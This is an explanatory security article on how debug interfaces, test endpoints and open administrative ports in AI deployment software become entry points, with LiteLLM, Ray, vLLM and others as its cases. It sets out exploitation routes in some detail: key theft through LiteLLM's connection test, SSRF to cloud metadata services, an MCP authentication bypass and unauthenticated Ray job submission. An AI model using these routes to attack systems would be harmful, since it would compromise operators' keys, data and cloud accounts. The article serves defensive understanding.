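# Debug interfaces, administrative endpoints and code injection as entry points into deployed AI systems

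## What interfaces does a deployed AI system have besides the prompt?

A deployed AI system consists of a model and the ordinary software around it: a program that loads the model and answers requests, a web page for users, a document store, and developers' tools for configuring, testing and repairing the system. Users normally see only the prompt, the text they send to the model. The other parts also accept messages over a network, and some of those messages delete a model, issue a password or start a program. An attacker who can send them does not need prompt injection, which tricks a model into following instructions hidden in text that it reads as data.

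A server is a program that waits for requests on a numbered port of its machine. It may offer dozens of endpoints on one port, each an address for a single function. An administrative endpoint accepts commands that change the software's settings, keys, models or jobs. A debug interface lets developers inspect or test a running system through a feature such as a log viewer, a memory profiler or a "test connection" button.

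Text and chat generation is a small share of what tools for running language models offer. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*, extracted 158 endpoints from the official documentation of 15 such tools and sorted them into 12 groups by function. Text and chat generation accounts for 23 of them. Image and audio functions form the largest group, with 32, and 28 endpoints load, list, inspect or delete models. The rest handle files (19), notebook sessions and computing clusters (16), fine-tuning jobs (10), the conversion of text into numerical vectors (9), system status and configuration (6), content moderation (5), the deployment of applications (4), document collections (3) and task queues (3). The count is probably too low because it covers only documented functions.

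### A support assistant, part by part

Suppose a customer uses a *web chat* to ask a company's AI assistant whether they can return a broken kettle. The chat sends the question to a workflow that an employee built in an *agent builder*, a web tool for connecting AI components. The workflow finds the returns policy in a *document database* and sends the question and the policy to an *AI gateway*, a server between the company's applications and its model providers. The gateway forwards them to an outside provider or to the company's own *inference server*, the program that loads a model and uses it to answer requests. In the background, developers use a *job cluster*, a group of machines for large computing jobs, to process new documents every night, and a data scientist tests code in a *notebook server*, which runs programs typed into a browser.

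Only the web chat has to face the public. It listens for customers' messages, usually on the standard port for encrypted web pages, 443.

The agent builder is meant only for the employees who edit workflows and the web chat's server, which runs the finished ones. Langflow, an open-source agent builder, listens on port 7860 and requires programs to send an API key, a secret string that works like a password. According to Langflow's *API keys and authentication*, a key carries the privileges of the person who created it. Someone who copies a key from the web chat's settings may therefore be able to open everything its creator could, including other workflows.

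The gateway exists largely to keep the company's provider keys in one place. In the set-up that LiteLLM's *Quickstart* describes, an open-source gateway listens on port 4000 and stores models, keys and spending records in a database. It gives each application a "virtual key", which can have its own budget, rate limit and list of permitted models. Whoever holds the master key can change anything, and by default that key is also the password for the administration pages. The intended callers are the company's applications and a few administrators.

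Customers have no reason to connect to the inference server or the document database. The inference server, here the open-source program vLLM on its default port 8000, should receive requests from the gateway and occasionally from an engineer who needs to pause it or change its model. The document database receives searches from the agent builder and new material from the job cluster.

The company runs its job cluster on Ray, an open-source framework that runs code across many machines. Ray's dashboard uses port 8265 by default and is intended for the company's own developers. Ray's *Security* states that anybody who can reach the ports of the dashboard, the job service or the interactive client can run any code on the cluster. AWS's *Ray Dashboard access and remote job submission* points out that the dashboard gives write access as well as read access, so its users can submit jobs, kill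 running processes and change the state of the cluster.

The notebook server has the fewest users of these interfaces, often only one. Jupyter, the standard notebook software, listens on port 8888, and anyone with access to it can run arbitrary code.

### Control plane and data plane

Engineers divide such a system into a data plane, which serves ordinary users' requests, and a control plane, which configures the thing that serves them. In the support assistant the division looks roughly like this:

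| Part | Data plane | Control plane |
|---|---|---|
| Web chat | Customers' messages | Chat settings, stored transcripts |
| Agent builder (Langflow) | Running a finished workflow | Editing workflows, accounts and stored keys |
| AI gateway (LiteLLM) | Model requests with a virtual key | Adding models and provider keys, issuing virtual keys |
| Inference server (vLLM) | Chat and other model requests | Pausing the server, replacing the model's weights |
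| Job cluster (Ray) | The output of jobs, as applications use it | Submitting and stopping jobs |
| Notebook server (Jupyter) | Running code in a notebook | Starting and stopping sessions, shutting the server down |
| Document database | Searches | Loading and deleting documents, managing accounts |

The administrative interface often shares a port with the model interface. In LiteLLM's *Quick Start*, the administration pages and model requests use the same address and port but different paths. A firewall that filters by port cannot block one and allow the other.

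vLLM's *Security* explains that an API key on the inference server protects only addresses that begin with certain prefixes. These cover most of the data plane, but the same port also offers a second route to the model, in a format compatible with Amazon's SageMaker service, that needs no key. Much of the control plane needs no key either, including commands that pause generation, abort other people's requests and update the model's weights. Because a chat request without the key fails, an operator could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the whole server is protected.

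The distinction barely applies to the job cluster and the notebook server, because their ordinary service is to run code, and someone who can run code on a machine can usually change its settings that way. Jupyter's developers advise treating permission to execute code as equivalent to having all other permissions.

### Can it reach the port, who is asking, and what may they do?

Whether a request succeeds depends on three checks in a fixed order. First, the request must reach the port. The server may then authenticate the sender, which means establishing who is asking. Finally, authorization determines what that person or program may do.

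Whether a client can reach the port depends first on the address the server listens on. A machine usually has several network interfaces, such as a public connection, a private one to neighbouring servers, and an internal loop back to the machine itself. A server that listens on 127.0.0.1 uses the internal loop, so only programs on the same machine can connect. A server that listens on 0.0.0.0 accepts connections on all interfaces. A firewall or a private network may still block connections from the internet, but the server's own configuration no longer does.

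Jupyter listens on 127.0.0.1 by default, while LiteLLM's start-up message shows 0.0.0.0. Ollama, an inference server popular on personal computers, listens on 127.0.0.1, port 11434, by default, according to its own documentation and *Ollama API Accessed from External Network*, a detection rule from the security software company Elastic. Hou and colleagues write that Ollama exposes its interface publicly by default, but the documentation is the better authority. The difference matters little in practice, because one setting changes the address to 0.0.0.0 and, as Elastic notes, Ollama has no authentication.

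Operators can also open ports without knowing it. vLLM uses a component of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to coordinate work between processors. vLLM's developers warn that this component can listen on all network interfaces even when the whole system runs on one machine. A server that listens only on 127.0.0.1 also becomes reachable from outside when another program on the same machine, such as a tunnelling tool, forwards outside requests to it.

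The products differ widely in authentication. Jupyter generates a secret token at start-up and requires it by default. Ray had no token authentication until November 2025, when version 2.52 added it as an option. Before that, as Saglam explained in *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* (2025), anyone with network access to the dashboard could interact with the cluster. According to Ray's documentation, tokens are the default for local clusters from version 2.59 and for all clusters from 2.61. In version 2.59, if a developer starts a cluster's main node by hand with no token on the machine, Ray shows a warning but leaves the cluster unprotected.

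Authorization is the check the support assistant is most likely to lack. Jupyter leaves it off by default, so any logged-in user can do everything. Langflow offers role-based permissions as an optional plugin, and its *Authentication and authorization overview* says most deployments need only authentication. Ray has no access controls between developers who share a cluster. LiteLLM is the exception among these products because it separates virtual keys from the master key. Elsewhere in the example, a stolen login tends to give an attacker as much access as an administrator's login would.

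### Terms for attacks and flaws

*Code injection* means getting a program to run instructions that an attacker supplied as data. If the agent builder had a field for a price formula, and the software pasted the field's contents into a program and ran it, a customer could enter commands instead of a formula. The result would be *remote code execution*, in which an attacker runs code of their choice on someone else's machine over a network. Remote code execution can also happen without injection. An attacker who reaches an unprotected Ray cluster can submit a job containing their own code, because Ray is designed to run the jobs it receives.

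*Server-side request forgery*, or SSRF, makes a server send a request to an address the attacker chose. If the assistant accepts a link to a photograph of the broken kettle and the inference server downloads the picture, a customer could supply a link to an internal address instead. The request then comes from inside the company's network, where other servers may trust it. Attackers often target the *metadata service*, an address inside a cloud machine that provides the machine's temporary credentials. Anyone who obtains these can act with the machine's permissions in the company's cloud account. vLLM's developers recommend restricting such downloads to a list of permitted domains. They also suggest that operators turn off redirects, since a permitted site could otherwise redirect the server to a forbidden one.

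Security teams track flaws by *CVE* number, a public identifier, and rate their severity from 0 to 10 with a *CVSS* score. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), a typical record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in MCP Inspector. This is a debugging tool for the Model Context Protocol, a standard by which AI applications call external tools and data sources. Versions before 0.14.1 did not authenticate requests between the tool's two halves, so a stranger could send a request that started commands. The flaw scores 9.4, but a high score does not mean that anyone has used a flaw. To check that, defenders consult the *KEV* catalogue, in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

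The same record also labels the type of mistake as CWE-306. The label comes from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a numbered list that the US non-profit MITRE maintains. Four of the list's classes recur throughout this subject.

MITRE's *CWE-306*, missing authentication for a critical function, applies to any unauthenticated function that "requires a provable user identity or consumes a significant amount of resources". Answering prompts ties up expensive processors, so an inference endpoint that anyone can use arguably meets the second criterion even if it reveals no settings. The attacker gains whatever privileges the open function has.

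MITRE's *CWE-489*, active debug code, covers products released with debugging features still on. MITRE's example is a login page where one extra parameter switches off the password check. vLLM fits this class only loosely. It has development endpoints, including one that lets the caller run arbitrary procedures inside the engine, but they are off until an operator turns on development mode, so the mistake would be the operator's.

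MITRE's *CWE-94* entry covers code injection. Its real cases include a mathematics component in a language-model framework that translated users' input into Python code and then executed it. MITRE also notes that the actions of injected code often go unlogged, which matters to investigators.

MITRE's *CWE-1188* covers insecure defaults, meaning unsafe settings that the maker expects an administrator to change. For example, Langflow's automatic login signs every visitor in as the superuser, an account with full powers. According to Shodan's *Vulnerability Details CVE-2026-9103*, this was on by default in versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0, and one endpoint issued long-lived superuser tokens without authenticating callers. Here an insecure default results in missing authentication, so the two classes overlap. The flaw has a severity score of 9.8, and a separate statistical forecast on the same record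 puts the chance of exploitation within 30 days at about 0.4 percent.

### Why AI software is prone to these weaknesses

Much of this software was developed in research settings, where everyone on the network was a colleague. Ray's developers still write that it "expects to run in a safe network environment", and they leave isolation to the network's operator. PyTorch's communication component performs no authorization, for speed, sends its messages unencrypted and accepts connections from anywhere. These choices are sensible inside a closed laboratory cluster but become dangerous when a company installs the same software on rented cloud machines. MITRE makes the general point under CWE-306 that data moved to the cloud can lose the protection an internal network provided.

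Making products quick to install also encourages open defaults. LiteLLM advertises a gateway "up and running in a minute", and the AI gateway in the example might well begin as one employee's trial on a spare machine. MITRE observes that developers often choose defaults that make a product as open and easy to use as possible, assuming an administrator will tighten them later. Hou and colleagues similarly conclude that many AI frameworks put ease of deployment ahead of secure defaults, though they infer this mainly from missing or outdated encryption.

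An intruder who gets in through one open port can reach far more than the machine behind it. The gateway holds the keys to every model provider the company pays, and the agent builder stores keys for databases and outside services. The job cluster needs cloud permissions to read and write the company's files. Customers' conversations pass through four of the seven parts.

Other kinds of software have the same weaknesses. MITRE's examples of missing authentication include industrial controllers, routers and a workflow management product whose default settings let every request in, a flaw listed in the KEV catalogue. Defaults in AI software have begun to get stricter. LiteLLM's quickstart installation does not start without a master key, and Langflow's official packages now ship with automatic login off. Older installations benefit less, because an existing Langflow configuration that explicitly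 turns automatic login on still overrides the new default after an upgrade. Turning it off does not cancel sessions or keys that the server has already issued.

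## How does a debugging or testing feature let an attacker in?

Suppose an employee adds a new model provider to the support assistant's gateway. Before sending customers' questions there, the employee can press a button to test whether the provider's address and key work. The test has to accept an address that nobody has approved yet, so anyone else who can press the button, or send the request behind it, can also choose the address the gateway contacts.

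Features that display information, such as log viewers and detailed error pages, pose a different risk. They help developers by showing what the program has just handled or holds in memory, which may include passwords and customers' messages. Developers also tend to write these features early and for their own use, with fewer checks than the finished functions around them. Sometimes there is a practical reason for this, since a diagnostic page that depends on the login system is no help when that system fails.

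### LiteLLM's connection test

LiteLLM, the gateway in the example, has a connection test of this kind. It works as follows:

1. A developer fills in a model configuration: the provider, the model, the network address to call and the API key to use.
2. In place of the key, the developer may write a reference to an environment variable, a named value that the operating system gives a program when it starts. Operators often keep secrets there. In vulnerable versions, LiteLLM looks up the reference on the server and substitutes the real value.
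3. LiteLLM sends a short trial prompt, together with the key, to the address in the configuration.
4. It reports whether the call worked.

In LiteLLM's connection test, an attacker enters the address of their own server and a reference to a secret they want, such as the gateway's master key. LiteLLM then looks up the secret and sends it to that server. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* describes a laboratory replay of a captured attack against a vulnerable copy. The server set up to collect the data received the real master key, along with the trial question "What's 1 + 1?", and LiteLLM reported that the test had succeeded.

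References to environment variables make sense in a configuration file because they keep the keys out of the file, and only an administrator can edit it. The mistake was to resolve these references in requests too, since a stranger may have written the request.

Even without the lookup, an attacker can use the test for server-side request forgery. Escape, a security-testing company, found that when a trial call failed, LiteLLM's error message repeated the other server's reply word for word, so an attacker could point the test at an internal service and read its reply. LiteLLM adds a fixed ending to the address, which limits the pages an attacker can request, but Escape argues that most internal services return something informative anyway.

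Attackers already try to steal keys this way. Between 7 April and 1 June 2026, Zenity Labs' honeypots, decoy systems that record attacks, captured 2,721 requests from 21 addresses. Of these, 2,704 went to the connection test and were attempts to make the decoy send its master key to one of two collecting servers. Another 16 went to the ordinary chat endpoint, and 14 of those pointed at the cloud metadata service. The remaining request added a model to the stored configuration. It looks more like a probe than a theft because the address in it pointed back to the decoy itself, although Zenity Labs calls that address attacker-controlled.

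All 2,704 requests to the connection test may have come from a single operator. They carried the same browser description and came from 19 addresses, each of which was active on a single day and typically sent exactly 159 requests. Zenity Labs infers that one automated tool was working through a rotating set of cloud machines.

The figures also don't show that anyone lost a key, since a decoy has none worth stealing. On a real gateway, the connection test requires administrator rights, and Escape confirmed that LiteLLM rejects an ordinary user's key. The attackers' requests included the example master key from LiteLLM's documentation, so the captured attack works only if the operator has kept that key or set no master key at all.

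### Why the 2024 fix missed it

LiteLLM's developers had already repaired a very similar flaw in 2024. According to GitLab's *CVE-2024-6587* (2024), a user could put a destination address into an ordinary chat request, and the gateway would send the request there with the company's OpenAI key attached. Version 1.44.8 began rejecting such requests unless the operator had allowed them.

The guard checks only the outermost fields of a LiteLLM request, but a field can contain other fields. A chat request carries the address in an outer field, where the guard finds it. The connection test takes the whole model configuration in a single field, so the address is one level further down and the guard misses it. Zenity Labs reproduced the theft on versions 1.74.0, 1.81.0 and 1.82.0, all much later than the fix.

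Escape reached the same diagnosis in its own tests in April 2026 and found the same gap in a second connection test, the one for search tools. The 2024 advisory concerns the chat endpoint, where the guard works, so Escape seems to have misread it when it writes that the guard fails on the endpoint it was meant to protect.

A change to the lookup stopped the observed theft. Since version 1.83.10, the connection test no longer resolves references to environment variables or local files when they arrive in a request, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3476* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software. Zenity Labs confirmed that version 1.83.14, released on 27 April 2026, rejects the captured request. Changing the lookup is a sturdier fix than lengthening the list of forbidden fields because it works however the attacker arranges the request.

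INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59819* (2026) lists the flaw's severity as 2.1 out of 10. LiteLLM's developers consider it minor because an attacker must already have privileged access. That assessment is fair for a gateway with a proper master key. On a gateway with no master key, every caller has that access, and the honeypot traffic could succeed there.

OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026), published in September, describes another flaw that exposed the provider keys stored in the gateway. Any logged-in user could still redirect a call to a server of their choice and receive the company's provider credentials. LiteLLM's checks still did not cover every sensitive setting, and they missed equivalent values in nested fields, paths and form data. The affected code included the health endpoints, a group that includes the connection test. Versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2 fixed the flaw, two years after the first guard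 was added.

### When testing a tool means starting a program

LiteLLM can also connect models to outside tools through MCP. A tool server may run on another machine, or LiteLLM may start it as a program on its own machine. In the second case, the configuration has to include the command that starts the program.

Two of LiteLLM's endpoints let users preview a tool server before saving it. To preview a local server, LiteLLM ran the command in the request. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *GHSA-V4P8-MG3P-G94G* (2026), explains that the endpoints checked for a valid key but not for the role of its holder. In the support assistant, anyone with a key issued to a single application could have run any command on the gateway with the gateway's privileges.

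LiteLLM already required the administrator role to save a tool server, so its developers had evidently seen that these configurations were sensitive. But they did not require that role to test a server, which runs the command in its configuration. The flaw, CVE-2026-42271, affects versions 1.74.2 to 1.83.6 and has a severity score of 8.7. Version 1.83.7 requires the administrator role for testing as well. The advisory classifies the flaw as command injection, which usually means that a program runs data as a command by mistake. Here the test feature was designed to run commands, but it did not check that the user was authorized to run them.

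Escape came close to finding this flaw. In its April tests, it pointed one of the two endpoints at a listening server to see whether LiteLLM would make a request. The server received nothing, and Escape stopped investigating. The test checked only for unwanted network requests, so it could not show that a different configuration would start a program.

At first an attacker seemed to need a valid key, but Horizon3.ai's *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710* (2026) describes an attack that needs none. The security company combined the LiteLLM flaw with one in Starlette, the web framework LiteLLM runs on. Starlette up to version 1.0.0 does not properly validate the Host header, the part of a request that names the site it is meant for, and Horizon3.ai used this to bypass LiteLLM's authentication. The Starlette flaw scores 6.5 by itself, while the combination scores 10. Some reports also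 credit Horizon3.ai with discovering the LiteLLM flaw, but in its own account the company claims only the combination.

CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to the KEV catalogue on 8 June 2026 and gave US federal civilian agencies until 22 June to deal with it (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)*, 2026). At the time, the attackers, their targets and the number of attempts were unknown, as was whether any attempt had succeeded or had used the Starlette flaw (The Hacker News, 2026).

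Upgrading to 1.83.7 still left the gateway exposed, because versions up to 1.83.13 had a separate chain of flaws that also let an attacker run code on the server, according to Daily Security Review's *Obsidian Finds CVSS 9.9 Attack Chain in LiteLLM AI Gateway*. Another test endpoint let administrators try out Python code for a content filter inside a restricted environment, but the code could break out of it, according to an advisory listed by DepScope.

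### Logs, profilers and expression evaluators

Some debug interfaces expose information to anyone who can connect to them. GPUStack is an open-source program that runs AI models across a group of machines with graphics processors. Each machine, called a worker, had log and debug endpoints that required no authentication. According to VulnCheck's *GPUStack Unauthenticated Information Disclosure via Worker Endpoints*, someone who could reach a worker's port could list the models running there and follow their logs live, including users' prompts and the models' replies. The researcher George Chen found the flaw, which affects versions up to 2.2.1.

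If the support assistant's inference server ran under GPUStack, a stranger could read the question about the kettle as the customer asked it. This could happen even if the company protected its stored transcripts carefully, because the log is a second, less protected copy of the same conversation.

The debug endpoint also let the stranger read memory profiles, which show what is using a program's memory, and change the log level, which sets how much detail the program records. An attacker could presumably raise the level to capture more or lower it to leave fewer traces, though VulnCheck describes neither. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58658* (2026) scores the flaw 8.8 on the current scale and 8.2 on the previous one. Nearly all of that reflects what an intruder can read, since VulnCheck rates the loss of confidentiality as high, the ability to change things as low and the effect on availability as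 none.

Milvus, a database for AI applications that could serve as the assistant's document store, had a more powerful debug endpoint. It evaluated expressions, so a caller could send it a small piece of code and get back the result. Callers needed a token, but Milvus derived it from a configuration value with a predictable default, so an outsider could work out the token. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-26190* (2026) adds that the same port, 9091, exposed the database's entire programming interface without authentication, including functions that change data and manage credentials.

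Port 9091 was nominally for metrics and management. An operator who opened it to let a monitoring system collect statistics would have exposed the whole database. Milvus fixed both problems in versions 2.5.27 and 2.6.10.

### Web debuggers left on in production

When a web application fails, visitors normally see a short message about an internal error. Developers need more detail to fix the problem, so many web frameworks offer a debug mode that provides it. The debug mode in Flask, a popular framework, and Werkzeug, the Python library it uses, goes further than most. Its error page lists the function calls that led to the failure, and a developer can open a console at any of them to run Python code inside the live program.

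On a public server, this console allows remote code execution by design. Werkzeug's *Debugging Applications* tells developers never to use it in production, which it defines as "anything that is not development, and anything that is publicly accessible". A demonstration that an employee shares publicly for an afternoon therefore counts as production. Flask's *Debugging Application Errors* says the console is still a major security risk even though it requires a PIN. Flask turns the debugger on by default when a developer starts its development server in debug mode.

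Keeping the application on the developer's own machine helps but has not always been enough. OSV's *GHSA-2g68-c3qc-8985* describes a flaw that let an attacker reach a Werkzeug debugger through the developer's browser, even when the debugger accepted only local connections. The flaw was hard to exploit because the developer had to visit the attacker's site and enter the debugger's PIN, and the attacker had to guess a URL in the application that would trigger an error.

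Debug mode can also stay on against the operator's wishes. Unfurl, a digital forensics tool, had a setting to turn it off, but the program read the value "False" as text, and Python treats any non-empty text as true. According to GitLab's *GHSA-vg9h-jx4v-cwx2* (2026), the debugger was active by default whatever the configuration file contained. The flaw is an instance of active debug code (CWE-489) and scores 9.3 in OSV's *CVE-2026-40035* (2026).

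Unfurl is not an AI product. The best-documented AI case involves Django, another Python web framework, whose debug mode shows a detailed error page but no console. In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx describe reviewing an AI assistant that a large organisation had put on the public internet. They found the address of the server behind it in a file that the assistant's web page loads into every visitor's browser, then sent that server a malformed request.

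Debug mode was on, so the server replied with an error page that contained the program's environment variables, including the administrator's username and password. The page also listed every endpoint on the server and showed the system prompt, the organisation's standing instructions to its model. The researchers logged in to the administration pages, which had no second authentication step. From there they could read every conversation and uploaded file, and could have changed the assistant's behaviour.

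The administration pages also displayed users' access tokens for Microsoft Entra ID, the organisation's login service, in readable form. The researchers decoded one and used it to make a sample request, which returned a full user profile. The token allowed access to every profile in the directory, which held millions of accounts. The researchers reported these problems to the organisation, which has since fixed them.

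The researchers did not have to interact with the model at any step, and debug mode was only the first of several mistakes. The password was so weak that, according to the researchers, an attacker could have guessed it using a list of common passwords. A second authentication step might have stopped them even after they had the password. Rehme and colleagues partly blame haste and the number of credentials that AI assistants collect to search documents and calendars for their users. The case doesn't show how often this happens, and their firm, SRLabs, describes it as "one case, not a population".

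### What the cases share

This weakness also occurs outside AI systems. *Hackers Exploit N-able MailAssure Flaw While AI Agents Exploit MONAI Label Zero-Day* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in November 2026 CISA listed a flaw in N-able's mail security product as exploited. The product's check of the connection to a staff directory let a logged-in user reach internal machines.

In each of these products, the server used its access on behalf of a caller who had no right to it. LiteLLM could read its own secrets and start programs on its machine, and the test endpoints let anyone who filled in the form do both. GPUStack's workers had access to every prompt because they had to answer it. The features mostly worked as intended, but their developers assumed the caller would be a trusted colleague, and the code did too little to verify this.

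Often the software already had a suitable check on a similar function. LiteLLM guarded its chat endpoint against redirected calls, but its connection test made the same kind of call without that protection. It also restricted saving a tool server but not trying one out. The names of these functions probably contributed to the mistake, because "test" and "preview" suggest an action without consequences. But a test call sends a real key, and a program that LiteLLM starts for a preview can do as much damage as one it starts for permanent use.

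## What does an open administrative interface give away, and is it a flaw?

An administrative interface exists to change a system, so an attacker who can use one doesn't need it to malfunction. They can run the same commands as the system's owner and get the same results.

In the support assistant, an administrator of the AI gateway can add and delete models, issue keys to applications and decide where each request goes. An attacker with those powers could delete the model that answers customers, which the company would notice within minutes. The attacker could also route customers' questions through a server under the attacker's control and pass the answers back, which might go unnoticed for months.

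The gateway's stored secrets are often worth more to an intruder than control of the assistant. An intruder who takes over a LiteLLM gateway can reach secrets including the master key, its database password and the key for every model provider, according to Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM*. LiteLLM encrypts the provider keys in its database, but the secret that decrypts them is on the same machine. Provider keys in a configuration file or an environment variable are in plain text.

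LiteLLM's administrators can also run programs, since they choose the command that starts a local MCP tool server. The Hacker News (2026) describes this as a design trade-off that LiteLLM's patches leave in place, so anyone who becomes an administrator can in effect run code on the LiteLLM server. In a demonstration from the same report, a developer typed "hello" and an attacker gained control of the developer's own computer, presumably by altering the reply.

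### LiteLLM's master key

LiteLLM's master key is the administrator's credential, and setting it also turns on authentication. According to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026), versions before 1.82.0 gave every incoming request full administrator rights if the key was left blank. An operator might instead expect a gateway with no key to refuse everyone.

*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the cloud security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. Of these, 294, or 9.6 percent, accepted the example master key from LiteLLM's setup guide. On 191 of the 294, the operator had set no key, so they would have accepted any key. The other 103 were still using the example key.

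These are different mistakes. Refusing to start without a key would have stopped the 191 gateways that had none, but the other 103 did have a key, set by the operator or an installer. In September 2026 the setup guide still included the example key, above a comment telling operators to replace it before any real use. Expert Insights' *LiteLLM Security Gaps Open Paths to Cloud Compromise* (2026) reports that, according to Wiz, two common ways of installing LiteLLM still came with the example key already set.

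The scan shows that a gateway accepted the key, but not what was behind the gateway. Some of the 294 may have been abandoned trials with no provider keys, and some may have been honeypots, whose owners want easy passwords to work. Wiz repeated the scan in August and found more than 85,000 apparent gateways, but judged most to be honeypots or test systems. The February figure is therefore the only usable one, and it predates most of the attacks that researchers recorded in 2026.

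Attackers do try these keys. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes traffic against administrative endpoints in which nearly all requests carried either no key or a well-known default. Zenity Labs saw nobody use an ordinary user's key, even though that would have been enough to exploit one of the flaws under attack. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* reports that attackers who got further in Wiz's honeypots searched the running LiteLLM program for its master key and checked which models it could reach.

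### From the gateway to the cloud account

The usual worry about a hijacked gateway is *LLMjacking*, security researchers' term for sending requests to expensive models that the victim's company pays for. Wiz wanted to know whether an administrator of the gateway could also get into the cloud account it runs in.

LiteLLM lets administrators create a pass-through endpoint, a route that forwards requests to any address they choose. It doesn't check whether that address is public or inside the company's network. Wiz's researchers pointed a route at the cloud provider's metadata service, and LiteLLM returned the machine's cloud credentials.

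The newer version of AWS's metadata service should make this harder. It answers only requests with particular headers (labelled fields sent with a web request), because someone who tricks a server into fetching an address usually can't control them. But LiteLLM has a documented feature that forwards the caller's headers, and Wiz used it to supply the required ones.

What an attacker can do with the credentials depends on the machine's permissions. If the company gave its gateway permission only to call models, the attacker gains little beyond what the gateway already offered. If the gateway shares a machine or a role with the nightly document jobs, the attacker can probably read the documents too. As of September 2026, nobody had reported an attacker using this method against a real company. Wiz accepts that the feature arguably works as intended, since LiteLLM's design treats administrators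 as trusted. The behaviour has no CVE number, and LiteLLM has not changed it.

A confirmed attack on the company behind LiteLLM has since shown how much an attacker can reach from one administrative key. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) traces the attack to the master key of a different product, the company's experimental Agent Platform, which ran coding agents.

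On 27 May 2026 an employee put a configuration file containing that key into a public code repository. The company spotted the error quickly, overwrote the file's history and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key. On 10 October an attacker used it to log in to the Agent Platform.

The platform needed access to GitHub, where the company keeps its code, so that its agents could propose changes. Someone had given the platform a token from the organisation owner's account, with all of the owner's permissions. The attacker copied the token and used it to collect more credentials from the company's automated build system, including those of two engineers. On 21 October the attacker published a malicious version of LiteLLM itself. It was available for about an hour and three quarters on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, and for nearly an hour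 longer as container images, which are ready-to-run copies of the software.

None of these steps depended on a software flaw. The interface required a key, and the attacker had the right one. The damage came from the platform holding the owner's token, since a token limited to proposing changes would have let the attacker do much less. Wang also notes that the company had relaxed its release approvals that week, although the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax them anyway.

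### A way around the key

Setting a strong master key closes every attack path in Wiz's study that requires the key, but one flaw didn't require it. LiteLLM's MCP endpoint, which connects users to outside tools, checks authentication separately from the rest of the gateway.

That check receives either a LiteLLM key or a token from an outside service such as GitHub, which LiteLLM is supposed to pass on to that service. The code first tried the credential as a LiteLLM key. If that failed, it treated the credential as an outside token and let the request continue with an empty identity. An invented credential also fails the first test, so LiteLLM let it through as well. Wiz confirmed the problem, CVE-2026-59822, on hundreds of gateways on the public internet.

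The bypass gives access only to tools that the operator has opened to every key, and it does not grant administrator rights. Shriki points out that LiteLLM's documentation recommends this setting for low-risk tools such as internal knowledge bases and calendars. A company's internal documents may be low-risk when only employees can read them, but the bypass exposed them to outsiders. If an open tool could query a database or write to a code repository, an attacker could use it to do the same.

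INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 on the current scale and 8.2 on the previous one. LiteLLM fixed it in version 1.84.0 in April 2026. Wiz's honeypots recorded the first attack on 7 July, ten weeks after the fix and one day before the CVE record appeared, so operators who waited for that record before upgrading did so after attacks had begun. CISA added the flaw to the KEV catalogue on 2 September.

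### Ray and the ShadowRay campaigns

Ray, the software on the support assistant's job cluster, is designed to run the code submitted to it, so an intruder doesn't need to find a way to turn administrator rights into code execution.

In *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz (2025) describe two waves of attacks on clusters whose owners had left the dashboard open to the internet. Both work at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting such attacks. Oligo had seen attacks since late 2023 and made the first campaign public in March 2024. It calls this the first known campaign against AI workloads in the wild. The attackers used the clusters to mine cryptocurrency, stole secrets, and copied data from running AI workloads.

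Oligo writes that attackers had compromised thousands of exposed servers by then, but also that it could see only a few thousand exposed servers at the time. Either the attackers had reached most of them or one of the two figures is imprecise.

The second campaign was discovered in early November 2025, though Oligo thinks it may have begun in September 2024. A different group, calling itself IronErn440, sent small trial jobs to addresses across the internet and watched which machines reported back. It sent those machines a second job that counted the cluster's processors and searched for cloud credentials. The group then used Ray's own scheduler, a standard function of the product, to place its software on every machine in the cluster. It didn't need the stolen passwords or further flaws that attackers normally use to spread through a company's network.

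Ray's dashboard also helped the attackers correct their code, because it shows why a job failed. On some clusters, it told the owners that the graphics processors were idle while the mining program was using them. The attackers also limited their use of ordinary processors to about 60 percent and shut down mining programs that rival groups had installed on the same machines.

The group kept its software on GitLab, a code-hosting service, and infected machines checked for updates there every 15 minutes. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. By 10 November the attackers had moved to GitHub, and when GitHub took down their repository on 17 November, they opened another the same day. Oligo suspects that a language model wrote much of their code, because it included tidy explanatory comments that attackers have little reason to write.

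Oligo's best-known figure is that more than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed by November 2025. This counts addresses that looked like Ray on Shodan, some of which Oligo says were honeypots. Oligo confirmed only an unspecified portion as vulnerable or compromised. Elsewhere, the same article gives the figure as over 200,000 and calls it a tenfold rise, which doesn't fit a starting point of a few thousand. The evidence that the attack happened is much stronger than the evidence for its size, because the researchers could read the attackers' jobs in the affected clusters' histories.

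Both campaigns used CVE-2023-48022, a weakness whose record is labelled "disputed" because Ray's maintainers disagree that it is a vulnerability. They hold that nobody should run Ray outside a "strictly-controlled network environment". They fixed some related problems and published advice on safe configuration, but for years they did not change the behaviour itself. The US National Vulnerability Database and Google's database of open-source flaws still list it, so a company's scanner can report the problem, but there is no particular version to upgrade to.

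### When the stranger is already inside

Ray's maintainers accept that some ways of reaching the dashboard are flaws. Saglam (2026) explains one on behalf of Anyscale, the company that develops Ray, in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*. It affected developers who ran Ray on their own computers, where only programs on the same machine should have been able to connect.

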